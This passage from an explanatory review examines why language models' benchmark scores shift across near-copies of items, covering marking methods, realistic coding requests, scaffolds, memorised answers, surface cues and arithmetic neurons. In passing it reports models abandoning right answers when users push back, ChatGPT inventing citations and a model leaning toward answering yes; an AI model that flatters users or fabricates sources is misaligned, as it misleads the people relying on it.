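| D | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Count each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. Half of the 16 answers are right, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
2. Find how much p varies between questions. Its average is 0.5, so its variance is (0.25 + 0 + 0 + 0.25)/4 = 0.125. This is the part due to item difficulty.
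3. Find how much the results vary within each question, which is p(1 − p), and take the average. This gives (0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/4 = 0.125, the part due to wording.
4. Divide the part due to wording by the total. The result, 0.125/0.25 = 50%, is the model's brittleness score.

A model that always solved A and B and always failed C and D would have the same 50% accuracy but a brittleness score of zero. To get a score across several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues add up the parts due to wording and divide by the sum of the totals. Most of the open models scored about 50%, and the commercial models scored above 25%.

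The brittleness score is the share of the variance in a model's results that comes from wording, so it can be high even when the results are very steady. Imagine a model that always solves 95 questions out of 100 and solves the other five in half of their wordings. Wording affects its results on only one question in 20, but its brittleness score is 51%, because there are no questions it always fails and so little variation in difficulty. This may partly explain why more than half of the variance on MMLU came from wording. Romanou and colleagues think that many models have reached a similar level on that test.

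The score also depends on which changes are chosen. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that more typing errors would raise it. It is therefore useful for comparing models that faced the same changes, but it is not a fixed property of a model.

### Right answers that the marking misses

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) object that much of this sensitivity comes from how answers are marked. Developers train chat models on instructions phrased in many ways, so it would be odd if changing the option labels from letters to numbers ruined their performance. But a new prompt can change how a model expresses its answer, and a program that looks for "C" may reject a reply that gives the correct option in words. Comparing the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" has a similar weakness, because the model might have begun its reply with something else. In both cases the score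 falls even though the model can answer the question correctly.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and the answer format. They marked the replies both with the usual automatic methods and with another language model, which judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer. On the science test ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under the usual marking ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the language model did the marking, the standard deviation was half a point.

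The model rankings also became steadier across templates. Hua and colleagues measured this with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For four small open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so the order of those four models still depended a good deal on the template.

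On the competition problems in MATH, the rankings were about equally steady whether a language model or the usual software marked the answers, with correlations of 0.96. The usual software already recognises different ways of writing the same expression, so a language model was not essential.

The objection applies most directly to Sclar and colleagues, who changed the format and compared answer probabilities. It also affects the study by Lunardi and colleagues, who took each model's most probable next token as its answer. Six of their weakest models, from several developers, had almost identical scores on every benchmark, as if they had all picked the same option every time. For those models, at least, the method probably did not measure knowledge.

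Brittlebench's multiple-choice tests count an answer only if the model puts it inside a specified tag. With worked examples in the prompt and quotation marks around the question, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7%, well below what guessing would give, so many of its answers were probably in the wrong form. In a separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5, Romanou and colleagues left out answers that their software could not read. In that analysis, three kinds of damage to the words lowered the model's accuracy by 2.8 points, from 92.0% to 89.2%. In the main results, the same three changes lowered it by between 4.3 and 6.5 points. The two analyses average the benchmarks differently, so unreadable answers may not explain the whole gap.

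Kostić and colleagues' SQuAD results allow a similar comparison because they marked the same answers in several ways. After the synonym changes, exact-match scores fell by an average of 4.2 points, while scores on a measure that gives credit for similar meaning fell by 1.8 points. Measures with partial credit tend to show smaller differences anyway, but this gap is what we would expect if strict marking exaggerated the effect. The objection to strict marking applies less to AMEGA, where a language model already marks the answers against clinical criteria.

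Better marking does not remove all the instability. Hua and colleagues asked people to mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The model was right under some templates and wrong under others for 27% of the questions, and for 48% of those from GPQA Diamond. The averages stayed steady because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. However, a model with an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt would still give mixed results on about 31% of questions over 12 attempts.

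Hua and colleagues also kept the questions unchanged. Their results are good evidence that instructions and answer format matter less than earlier studies suggested, but they do not show that models handle reworded questions equally well.

### Coding tasks as users would write them

Many coding benchmarks avoid the problem of answer matching because they run the model's program and test what it does. The best known is SWE-bench Verified. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes it as 500 Python problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. The model receives a program's code and a report of an issue, and has to write a change that resolves the issue.

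These reports are more detailed and formal than what people usually type to a coding assistant. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared reports from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro with 718 opening requests from real users. Of the real requests, 88% contained only a description of the problem, sometimes with a few extras such as a link, compared with 7% of the benchmark reports. The style was casual in 87% of the real requests and formal in 94% of the reports.

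*Saving SWE-Bench* (2025) had already turned such reports into user-style requests. Kim and colleagues point out that this earlier benchmark changed several things at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused a drop in scores. They therefore rewrote 381 tasks to vary the style and the information separately, while keeping the code and tests the same.

With realistic requests, the average success rate of seven models fell by 6.4 points, from 46.8% to 40.4%. The evidence for this drop is much stronger than the evidence for a change in ranking. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 53.9% to 45.9% but stayed in first place. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second, but the models in second to fifth place had started within 1.7 points of one another. Kim and colleagues report a statistically significant shift of 3.7 points between MiMo V2.5 Pro and Qwen3.7 Plus, but the two models' average scores imply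 a shift of only 1.5 points.

The separate tests link the fall more to the loss of certain information than to the change in style. When Kim and colleagues changed only the style, average success across four models did not change for bug fixes and fell by 1.8 points for requests for new features. None of the eight individual comparisons was significant. Removing the description of what the program should do instead of failing lowered success on bug fixes by 8 points, and every model did clearly worse. Removing the steps for reproducing the bug and the details of the user's system had little effect. For new features, leaving out the reason for the request lowered success by 3.4 points on average.

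So most of the fall does not reflect sensitivity to wording. Suppose a program crashes when a file is empty, and the full report specifies that it should return an empty list. A model given only "it crashes on empty files, fix it" might make the program show a warning, which would stop the crash but fail a test that expects the list. The shorter request omits the required behavior, which makes the task different and harder even though the code and tests are the same. The result is still useful for judging how well a coding assistant will handle brief requests. Kim and colleagues note that the seven models did not include the strongest available at the time.

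Damaged wording can also cause very large drops in coding scores, because models copy the damage into their programs. When Romanou and colleagues altered HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, changes such as splitting words cut Qwen-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models often copied broken names, such as "numbe r" for "number", and the programs no longer ran. A person who copied the name exactly would have had the same problem, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary rewording.

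### Settings and surrounding software

Scores can also change when the question stays the same but the instructions or settings around it differ. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared four public programs for running GPQA Diamond and found that each used its own instructions and settings. When it tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. These differences were not statistically significant, and the test's margin of error is about six points either way because it has only 198 questions. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that most developers' own GPQA scores were close to the ones it measured.

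The effects are larger when a model carries out a task in many steps. For these tasks, the model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and passes its commands to a computer. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, more than the average loss Kim and colleagues found with realistic requests. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and limits on the length of the models' work, and scores improved significantly, according to the change log for Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

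The company that runs an open model can matter even more. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on GPQA Diamond through some providers and less than 40% through others. Epoch AI traced many such differences to technical faults: some providers refused requests because there were too many, and others cut answers short. In this experiment, Epoch AI counted an answer as wrong if it had not arrived after several attempts.

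These are changes in the measurement, because the question and the standard for a right answer stay the same. We can't learn from a lost answer whether the model could solve the problem, so one provider's failure to deliver GLM-4.6's answers is not evidence that the model is unstable at science.

Scaffolds are less clear-cut, since better tools can let a model do things it otherwise could not. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete* argues that a coding agent's capability is inseparable from its environment. In its tests, models explored the code and ran commands 1.5 to 2 times as much in their developers' own software as in a generic scaffold, and scored noticeably higher. On this view, the score measures the model and the scaffold together. But the task is still the same bug in the same program, so a different score with a new scaffold does not show that the model fails on a close variant. To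 test that, researchers must keep the scaffold and settings fixed while they change the request, as Kim and colleagues did by running every model in the same simple scaffold.

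## Why would a model solve one item and fail a near copy?

Chance, faulty variants and marking errors do not account for all failures on near copies. There are four main explanations for the rest. The model may have recalled the original item's answer. It may have recalled a method and applied it to a variant that needs a different one. It may have relied on a cue in the original's wording that the variant lacks. Or it may have no single procedure for the task, only many partial rules that cover some numbers better than others. All four can be true of the same model, but each predicts a different pattern of failures, so researchers can test for them separately.

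### Recalled answers

A model that recalls answers should do better on published items than on new ones of equal difficulty. It should also sometimes answer correctly when part of the question is missing.

Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a set of new problems, to compare with the published ones in GSM8K. Models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of 2024 did about equally well on both sets. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so it can't have relied on recall alone.

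To check whether the falls came from contamination, Zhang and colleagues used the fact that language models tend to assign a higher probability to text they were trained on. For each model, they calculated

(1/c) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …],

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the successive pieces of a GSM8K problem, p is the probability the model gives to each piece after seeing the ones before it, and c is the number of characters. Models with higher values tended to have larger falls, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest falls, a version of Mistral trained on step-by-step solutions, had a fairly low value. The Llemma models had high values and hardly any fall, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination is probably only part of the explanation.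 Developers may also have trained their models on similar problems, or released whichever version scored best on GSM8K.

Removing part of the question is a more direct test of recall. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the beginning of problems from MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B continued with the exact words of the original, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the right answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different problem. The table shows the results when models received the first 60% of each problem. LiveMathBench is a set released after the Qwen2.5 models.

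| Model | MATH-500: rest of the problem reproduced exactly | MATH-500: right answer | LiveMathBench: rest of the problem reproduced exactly | LiveMathBench: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 2.4% | 0% | 1.0% |

The comparison with Llama matters because some endings are easy to guess. Given 80% of each problem's text, Llama completed 17.8% of the MATH-500 problems exactly. But guessing cannot plausibly explain Qwen's results, because guessing would have worked on the newer problems too.

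Wu and colleagues also trained the Qwen model further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its answers. Its MATH-500 score rose even when the rewards were random, but on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so Wu and colleagues think the training helped the model produce answers it had already stored. Some of the gain came from the model adapting to the answer format.

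A model that has memorised a problem may still be able to solve it. Huang and colleagues tested a further-trained version of the same Qwen model on MATH-Perturb. It scored 58.3% on original problems from the MATH test set and 53.9% on simple edits of those problems, which had different answers. If it had only been reciting memorised answers, it would have scored close to zero on the edits.

Recall is harder to detect in coding tasks, where knowledge of a program is also a legitimate skill. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave models an issue report and the name of the program, but none of its code, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A developer who knew the program well might do the same, so the model's lower accuracy on other tasks is more informative. It was about 59%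 on mostly newer issues from the same programs and about 55% on issues from seven other popular programs, including NumPy and PyTorch.

The gap between older and newer issues is better evidence of recall, because both sets come from the same programs, which the model should know equally well. However, the newer issues may be harder to locate, or the files may have changed since the model's training. In another test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that needed fixing and asked models to rewrite them. They then measured the share of five-token sequences in each model's code that also appeared in the real fix. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on the newer issues and 13.9% on the other programs.

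*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a test that starts with even less information. Experts reveal an issue to the model piece by piece and check whether its replies contain details they haven't yet shown it. *BenchChecker* (2026) points out that a model that has memorised a fix will still fail the task if it applies the fix in the wrong place.

### Recalled methods

A model that has learned a method but not when to use it should still solve problems with new names and numbers. It should fail when a small edit makes the method unsuitable, giving the answer the old method would produce. Some of the errors on MATH-Perturb's hard edits fit this pattern. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) found a similar weakness on classic elementary problems in Chinese. Leading models' performance fell by more than 50% after subtle changes to the conditions, and neither extra instructions nor worked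 examples fixed this.

These tests can't show what the models learned in training, because outsiders don't know what was in the training data. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, therefore did the training themselves, using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Here is a small example:

- Ann says, "Ben is a knave."
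- Ben says, "We are both knights."

If Ben were a knight, both would be knights, but then Ann's statement would be false. So Ben is a knave and Ann is a knight. Now suppose Ben says, "At least one of us is a knave." If he were a knave, his statement would be true, which is impossible. So he is a knight, which makes Ann's statement false and Ann a knave. The edit reverses the answer, but testing each possibility still works.

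Xie and colleagues wrote software that generated such puzzles for two to eight people, solved them, and replaced a statement or part of one so that the solution changed. They trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, then tested them on the training puzzles, on altered versions of those puzzles and on new ones. They defined a memorisation score as

(puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after the change) / all puzzles.

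For up to about half of the eight-person training puzzles, the models could solve the original but not the altered version. That share includes ordinary slips. But among the puzzles the models could solve, they generally failed the altered version more often when they had trained on the original than when the puzzle was new to them.

But the models also got better at new puzzles while they were memorising the old ones. In a made-up example, a model early in training solves 20 of 100 training puzzles, and 5 of those also in altered form, so its memorisation score is 15%. Later it solves 95, and 47 of those also in altered form, so its score is 48%. The model has many more stored answers, but it can also solve 47 puzzles in both forms instead of 5. The share of its solved puzzles that it fails once they are altered has dropped from 75% to 51%. Xie and colleagues found the same combination in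 Llama3-8B. Its memorisation score rose while it failed a smaller share of its solved puzzles after they were altered.

The same training can therefore produce both memorisation and reasoning. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only the final answers, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, compared with almost none before. Guessing would succeed once in 256 attempts, because each of the eight people could be either a knight or a knave. Training on puzzles of one size also generally helped with other sizes. Llama3-8B improved even when trained on answers that were wrong about some of the people, perhaps because the rest of each answer was right. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when every training answer contained such errors.

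When Xie and colleagues swapped the definitions, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, the models' accuracy fell close to zero. We'd expect this from a model that reasons correctly but ignores the new definitions, because it would label every person wrongly. A confused model would get some of the smaller puzzles right by chance.

### Surface cues

A surface cue may also have contributed to the errors on puzzles with swapped definitions. The word "knight" went with truth-telling in every training puzzle, and it suggests honesty in ordinary writing too, so a model could rely on the word and ignore the definition. Renaming the two roles hurt performance far less than swapping their definitions.

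A model that relies on a surface cue, like the simple classifier that labelled SNLI items without seeing the premises, should do well on new items written the same way. It should fail when someone removes the cue or makes it point to a wrong answer.

In coding benchmarks, the cue may be a hint in the issue report. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), Aleithan and colleagues read 251 fixes that a GPT-4 system had written for SWE-bench and found that the issue report contained the complete solution in 32.67% of cases. Copying a fix from the report is much easier than finding one, so success on such an issue is weak evidence that the model could fix the same bug without the hint.

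*BenchChecker* looked at bugs whose fixes the models had not seen before. The models failed to repair 25 of them, and none of those 25 bug reports contained an explicit hint about the solution. This fits the idea that models depend on hints, but 15 of the 25 bugs also required changes in more than one file, which makes a bug harder to fix with or without a hint. A better test would add hints to some of these reports, or remove them from reports of bugs that the models had fixed, without changing the code.

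Liang and colleagues came closer to this with their file-naming test. About 27% of the SWE-bench Verified reports mentioned the file that needed changing, so they repeated the analysis without reports that contained file paths or import statements. The accuracy of o3 fell from 76% to 70% on SWE-bench Verified and from about 55% to 47% on the other programs. The cue had helped on both sets, but removing it did not shrink the gap between them, so the gap must have another cause, such as recall.

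### Many partial rules

A model can also fail a near copy even if it neither memorised the original nor relied on its wording. Children learn one procedure for subtraction that works for any two numbers. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024) looked inside four models, including Llama3-8B, to see whether they had learned a similar procedure.

A language model contains many layers of computing units called neurons. Each neuron becomes more or less active depending on the text, and its activity raises or lowers the scores of possible next words or numbers. Llama3-8B treats every whole number up to 1,000 as a single piece of text, so it completes "226 − 68 =" by picking 158 in one step from about a thousand numbers.

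Nikankin and colleagues looked for the parts of the model that mattered by replacing a part's activity with its activity on a different sum, such as 21 + 17, and measuring the effect on the answer. For each of the four basic operations, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each layer of the later half of the model were enough to produce most of the right answers. One neuron was active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons responded to features such as an even first number or a particular remainder after division.

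Suppose, as a simplified example, that one such rule favours numbers from 150 to 180, another favours numbers ending in 8, and a third favours numbers from 140 to 165. Only 158 fits all three. If the third rule does not respond to this sum, 158, 168 and 178 are tied, and the model may give a wrong answer.

Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by switching off the neurons behind one type of rule at a time. Average accuracy fell by 29 points from about 95% on sums to which the rule applied, and fell less on other sums. The remaining accuracy makes sense if several rules support each answer. They also compared 50 sums that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The rules gave slightly less total support to the right answer on the sums it got wrong, although those sums had no fewer relevant rules.

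If this account is correct, a model may solve one sum and fail another of the same size, even though it has memorised neither. Changing the numbers in a word problem could affect whether the model solves it, while changing the names should make little difference. Giving the model a calculator should remove these failures. Partial rules could also be one reason scores fall as the numbers get larger.

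The study is limited because the researchers chose which types of rule to look for and tested only short sums that the models answered without written working. Models that read numbers one digit at a time might learn something closer to the school procedure.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found evidence of a more unified procedure in three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. The models represent a number a partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles, like the hand on a clock face. The position on a circle with T marks is

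[cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

To add 26 and 38, a model in effect turns hands on several clocks. On a clock with ten marks, the hand starts at 6, moves 8 marks past the top and lands on 4, the last digit of 64. On a clock with 100 marks, it lands on 64 itself. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a model's representation of a number with one calculated from a formula based on such circles, the replacement had about 86% of the original's effect on the answer.

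The two accounts may partly describe the same thing, since a neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 could be responding to the circle with ten marks. But Nikankin and colleagues argue that such circles are only part of the mechanism. The formula also worked less well for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5. Scattered errors alone are not evidence of partial rules, because a model could have a single procedure for addition and carry it out imprecisely. GPT-J, the model that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied most closely, got only 80.5% of two-digit sums right.

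In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), Naganna, Sijan and Kalita asked why a model might solve a calculation written in symbols but fail the same calculation in a word problem or a line of code. They found that three Llama models used many of the same neurons for all three forms. When a model solved a calculation in one form but failed it in another, they copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction.

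The model does not seem to need separate arithmetic neurons for each form. In the failed attempts, the shared neurons were present but had the wrong activity, perhaps because the model had processed the problem incorrectly at an earlier stage. But the experiment does not show where the failure began. The copied activity came from layers where the answer was already partly computed, so copying it may have given the model the answer.

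### What a fall in the score leaves open

Each of the four explanations can produce the same fall in a model's score. The table shows results from MATH-Perturb for three models on the original problems and their simple edits. Of the 279 originals, 164 came from the public training set of MATH and 115 from its test set.

| Model | All: original → edit | Training set: original → edit | Test set: original → edit |
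|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% → 7.5% | 32.3% → 7.3% | 5.2% → 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% → 31.5% | 45.1% → 35.4% | 24.3% → 26.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% → 58.4% | 62.8% → 57.3% | 67.0% → 60.0% |

MetaMath-13B, a model specialised in mathematics, lost about 14 points overall. The whole loss came from the training problems, where it solved 53 originals but only 12 edits. On the test problems, it solved six originals and nine edits. The best explanation is that the model recalled particular training problems. If the edits had been harder, had caused arithmetic errors with the new numbers, or had removed a cue, its score should have fallen on the test problems too. That score was already too low to fall by much, but a proportional loss would have left it solving only one or two of the edits. The model had probably stored answers or whole solutions, because a method it could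 apply to new numbers would also have worked on the simple edits.

Llama-3.1-8B lost 5 points of accuracy overall, all on the training problems, which suggests some recall. It still did better on edits of training problems than on edits of test problems, so it may also have learned reusable methods from the training set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 6 points overall, with losses on both sets. Its loss on the test problems was only eight questions, which could be due to chance, harder edits, arithmetic slips, a missing cue, or recall, since the test set is also public. Giving Claude the first 60% of each original problem would test for recall, and letting it use a calculator on the edits would show how many failures were arithmetic slips.

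## Do more capable models give more stable results?

In several of the experiments above, the stronger models' scores fell less. New names and numbers lowered Phi-3.5-mini's score on GSM-Symbolic by about six points but left GPT-4o's almost unchanged. The quotation marks that lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by more than 20 points lowered Claude Opus 4.5's by about two. If this pattern is general, results may become more stable as models improve. But high accuracy can look like stability, because a model that gets nearly everything right has few wrong answers that could differ between variants.

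### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that stability comes with mastery of a task. They tested nine open models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, which ranged from IMDB (classifying film reviews as positive or negative) to GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They ran each example in 24 versions that differed in wording, worked examples, temperature or stray characters. They counted a model as consistent on an example only if all 24 answers agreed, whether or not they were right.

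Across the models and datasets, consistency rose almost linearly with accuracy, which explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that researchers may not need to put so much effort into measuring stability, because it will improve as accuracy does.

Some of this link is unavoidable, since a model that is always right is always consistent. To allow for this, they compare each model with a random baseline, which is the chance that all 24 answers would agree if each independently had the same chance p of being correct (roughly p²⁴). The table shows this baseline and the lowest arithmetically possible consistency at four levels of accuracy.

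| Average accuracy | Lowest possible consistency | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 96% | 4% | 38% |
| 99% | 76% | 79% |
| 99.9% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

High accuracy guarantees high consistency only when it is very close to 100%. A model with 96% accuracy on 100 examples, each tested in 24 versions, gives 96 wrong answers out of 2,400. Those errors could fall on 96 different examples, leaving only four with the same answer on all 24 versions. They could also all fall on the same four examples, and if the model repeats the same mistake across all versions of an example, it is consistent on all 100.

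On IMDB, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and were consistent on 81% to 94% of the reviews. The random baseline was 33% to 54%, so arithmetic alone does not explain the result.

But the random baseline is easy to beat, because it treats every review as equally hard. Suppose 96 reviews are clear and four are sarcastic, and a model always misclassifies the sarcastic ones and no others. Its mistakes fall on the same reviews every time, so it is perfectly consistent and scores far above the baseline. Running a single version of each review 24 times would give a stricter baseline.

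The figure of 92.4% also reflects differences between tasks more than differences between models, because it combines very easy datasets with very hard ones. Within a dataset, accuracy can be a poor predictor of which model is more consistent. On IMDB, the models differed by only two points in accuracy but by 13 in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller one on 56%. On MMLU, they differed by six points in accuracy and 40 in consistency.

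Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also analysed ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, where model size made no such difference. On one ToRR dataset, Llama 3.1 scored 36% with 405 billion parameters and 37% with 70 billion, and both models had a stability score of 49%.

The study is good evidence that models are steadier on tasks that are easy for them. More tasks are easy for a more capable model, so it should be steady on more of them. The study is weaker evidence for another conclusion that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues draw, that such tasks are already safe to hand over to models. Even on IMDB, between 6% and 19% of the reviews got conflicting labels. The 24 versions also included no method-changing edits, and none of the nine models was commercial.

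### Old findings on newer models

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, re-tested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they repeated the original set-up, fitted a trend line to the results by release date, and estimated how much of the original effect remained at the end of September 2026.

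A finding counted as expired if a fifth or less of its original effect remained. Of the 50 findings, 22 (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger.

Many of the 50 findings have nothing to do with close variants. One is that ChatGPT made up 55% of its citations in 2023, and others concern social bias or attempts to get round a model's safety training. But several do compare versions of the same task:

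- Arithmetic in unusual number bases, where GPT-4 did so badly in 2023, is among the expired failures.
- Models used to miss a fact in the middle of a long text more often than one near the start or end. This has expired too.
- The tendency to abandon a right answer when the user challenges it has also expired, as has the tendency to leave more questions unanswered in Arabic than in English.
- The "reversal curse" has only weakened. A model with this problem can complete "A is B" but not "B is A".
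- Trouble with instructions spread over several turns of a conversation has weakened as well.

These results are a strong reason not to assume that a weakness from 2023 or 2024 still exists, but they are weaker evidence that models have become stable in general. Developers know about widely cited failures and can train their models on similar examples. The training data of later models may also include the original papers and their test questions. We would need unpublished variants to tell whether models have improved in general or only on well-known failures. An effect can also fade in the overall trend while remaining strong in some models.

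Tests that repeat the same question have shown a smaller improvement. Mesut Cicek and colleagues at Washington State University asked ChatGPT ten times whether research supported each of 719 hypotheses from business journals. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT*, the share of hypotheses it got right all ten times rose from 66.3% with the free version in mid-2024 to 72.9% with GPT-5 mini a year later. But GPT-5 mini correctly rejected only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses, which suggests that much of its consistency may have come from a tendency to answer yes.

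### One gamble in many formats

The gamble study by Mikaelson and colleagues also found that newer models were steadier. The study estimated the sure payment that each model treated as equal in value to a 50% chance of 20 tokens. To look for a trend, they tested 15 OpenAI models across five generations, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, with up to three sizes per generation.

The estimate generally varied less with each new generation of models, both between repeated runs and between question formats, although the smaller GPT-5.4 models were exceptions. Within a generation, the estimate varied less for larger models. This comparison covered changes such as the order of the options and whether the model had to explain its choice. It did not include the rewrites and added sentences that the researchers used on the newest models, so it provides little evidence about sensitivity to wording.

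Mikaelson and colleagues think the newer models are steadier because they are more likely to calculate. The gamble's expected payment is half of 20 tokens, or 10, so a model that only compares expected payments will take any larger sure amount and refuse any smaller one, however the question is laid out. Among the full-size models, the sure amount at which the model was indifferent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the researchers count as fully neutral towards risk.

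Claude Opus 5 is an exception and was the least stable of the four leading models in the study. Showing it all the sure payments together instead of separately moved its estimate by 1.46 tokens, and swapping the order of the options moved it by 0.95. Neither change affected Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.6.

Claude Opus 5 was also more averse to risk than the other three models. A risk-averse model has to weigh safety against gain, and no simple calculation determines where it should switch from one option to the other, so a small change in the question may change its answer. If so, the other models may have been more stable because of the rule they applied rather than greater ability. All of these stability results also come from a single gamble, and a model that answers it by calculation may be less stable on a question with no obvious calculation.

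### Easy questions, sixteen answers

If models become more stable as they master a task, the best ones should be almost perfectly stable on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested this with 544 text and image prompts. In one, the model sees a neon sign and must name the colour of the third letter of each word. In another, it must say how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

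The prompts form 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but not the underlying logic. The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. They solved every family at least once, for an any-correct score of 100%, but their all-correct score, which requires success on every attempt, averaged only 85.8%.

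The all-correct score covers 16 answers per family, four attempts at each of the four prompts, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best results, with 97.8% on single attempts. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have got all 16 answers right in

0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70%

of families. It actually did so in 92.4%. For single-attempt scores of 96% to 98%, independent errors would give all-correct scores of 52% to 72%, and the five best models scored between 80.5% and 92.4%. So the drop from about 97% to 85.8% is smaller than chance mistakes alone would produce, and it does not show that the variants made the models less accurate.

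The high all-correct scores mean that the mistakes were concentrated in a few families. GPT-6.2 Astra got 2.2% of all answers wrong, but it made mistakes in only 7.6% of families. It averaged about 4.6 wrong answers out of 16 in those families, so its results were quite unsteady there and completely steady in the other families.

An average of 4.6 is close to what we would see if the model always failed one variant and solved the other three, or if it failed each of the four variants about 30% of the time. The first pattern would suggest that something in the failed variant causes the failures. The second would suggest random variation on a kind of task that the model has not fully mastered. We cannot tell the two patterns apart from the all-correct score, because it combines repeated attempts with variants.

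Comparing all 18 models suggests that more capable models give more stable results. The weakest model solved about 99% of the families at least once, nearly as many as GPT-6.2 Astra, but it solved only 18.6% every time. The two models therefore differ mainly in how consistently they succeed.

The order of the leading models is less predictable. Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's flagship, had an all-correct score of 80.5%, and Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest general models, had 73.7%. This may be partly because the exam depends heavily on vision, and a model that is excellent at mathematics or programming can still misread a picture. Misread images caused 73% of all wrong answers. Most often, a model misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. Giving the models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text and symbols.

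How the team chose the seeds also affects the scores. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also looked for questions on which a failure would seem absurd. An all-correct score of 85.8% therefore probably understates how well models do on easy questions in general.

This selection also makes it harder to compare models over time. Kelly (2026), in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, says that leading models made significant progress on the exam in six months. The team chose the seeds in May and June 2026 to make the models of that time fail. It did not choose them to make newer models fail, so newer models would tend to score higher even if they were no better.

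Human raters also made mistakes on these questions, answering correctly 90.8% of the time on a single attempt, according to Faisal, even though the final set kept only seeds that at least three of four raters had answered correctly. The best models were more accurate than the raters. We can't tell from single attempts how often a person would get all 16 answers right. If people's mistakes were independent, they would do so 21% of the time, but their mistakes probably cluster on particular questions too.

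### Agents over two years

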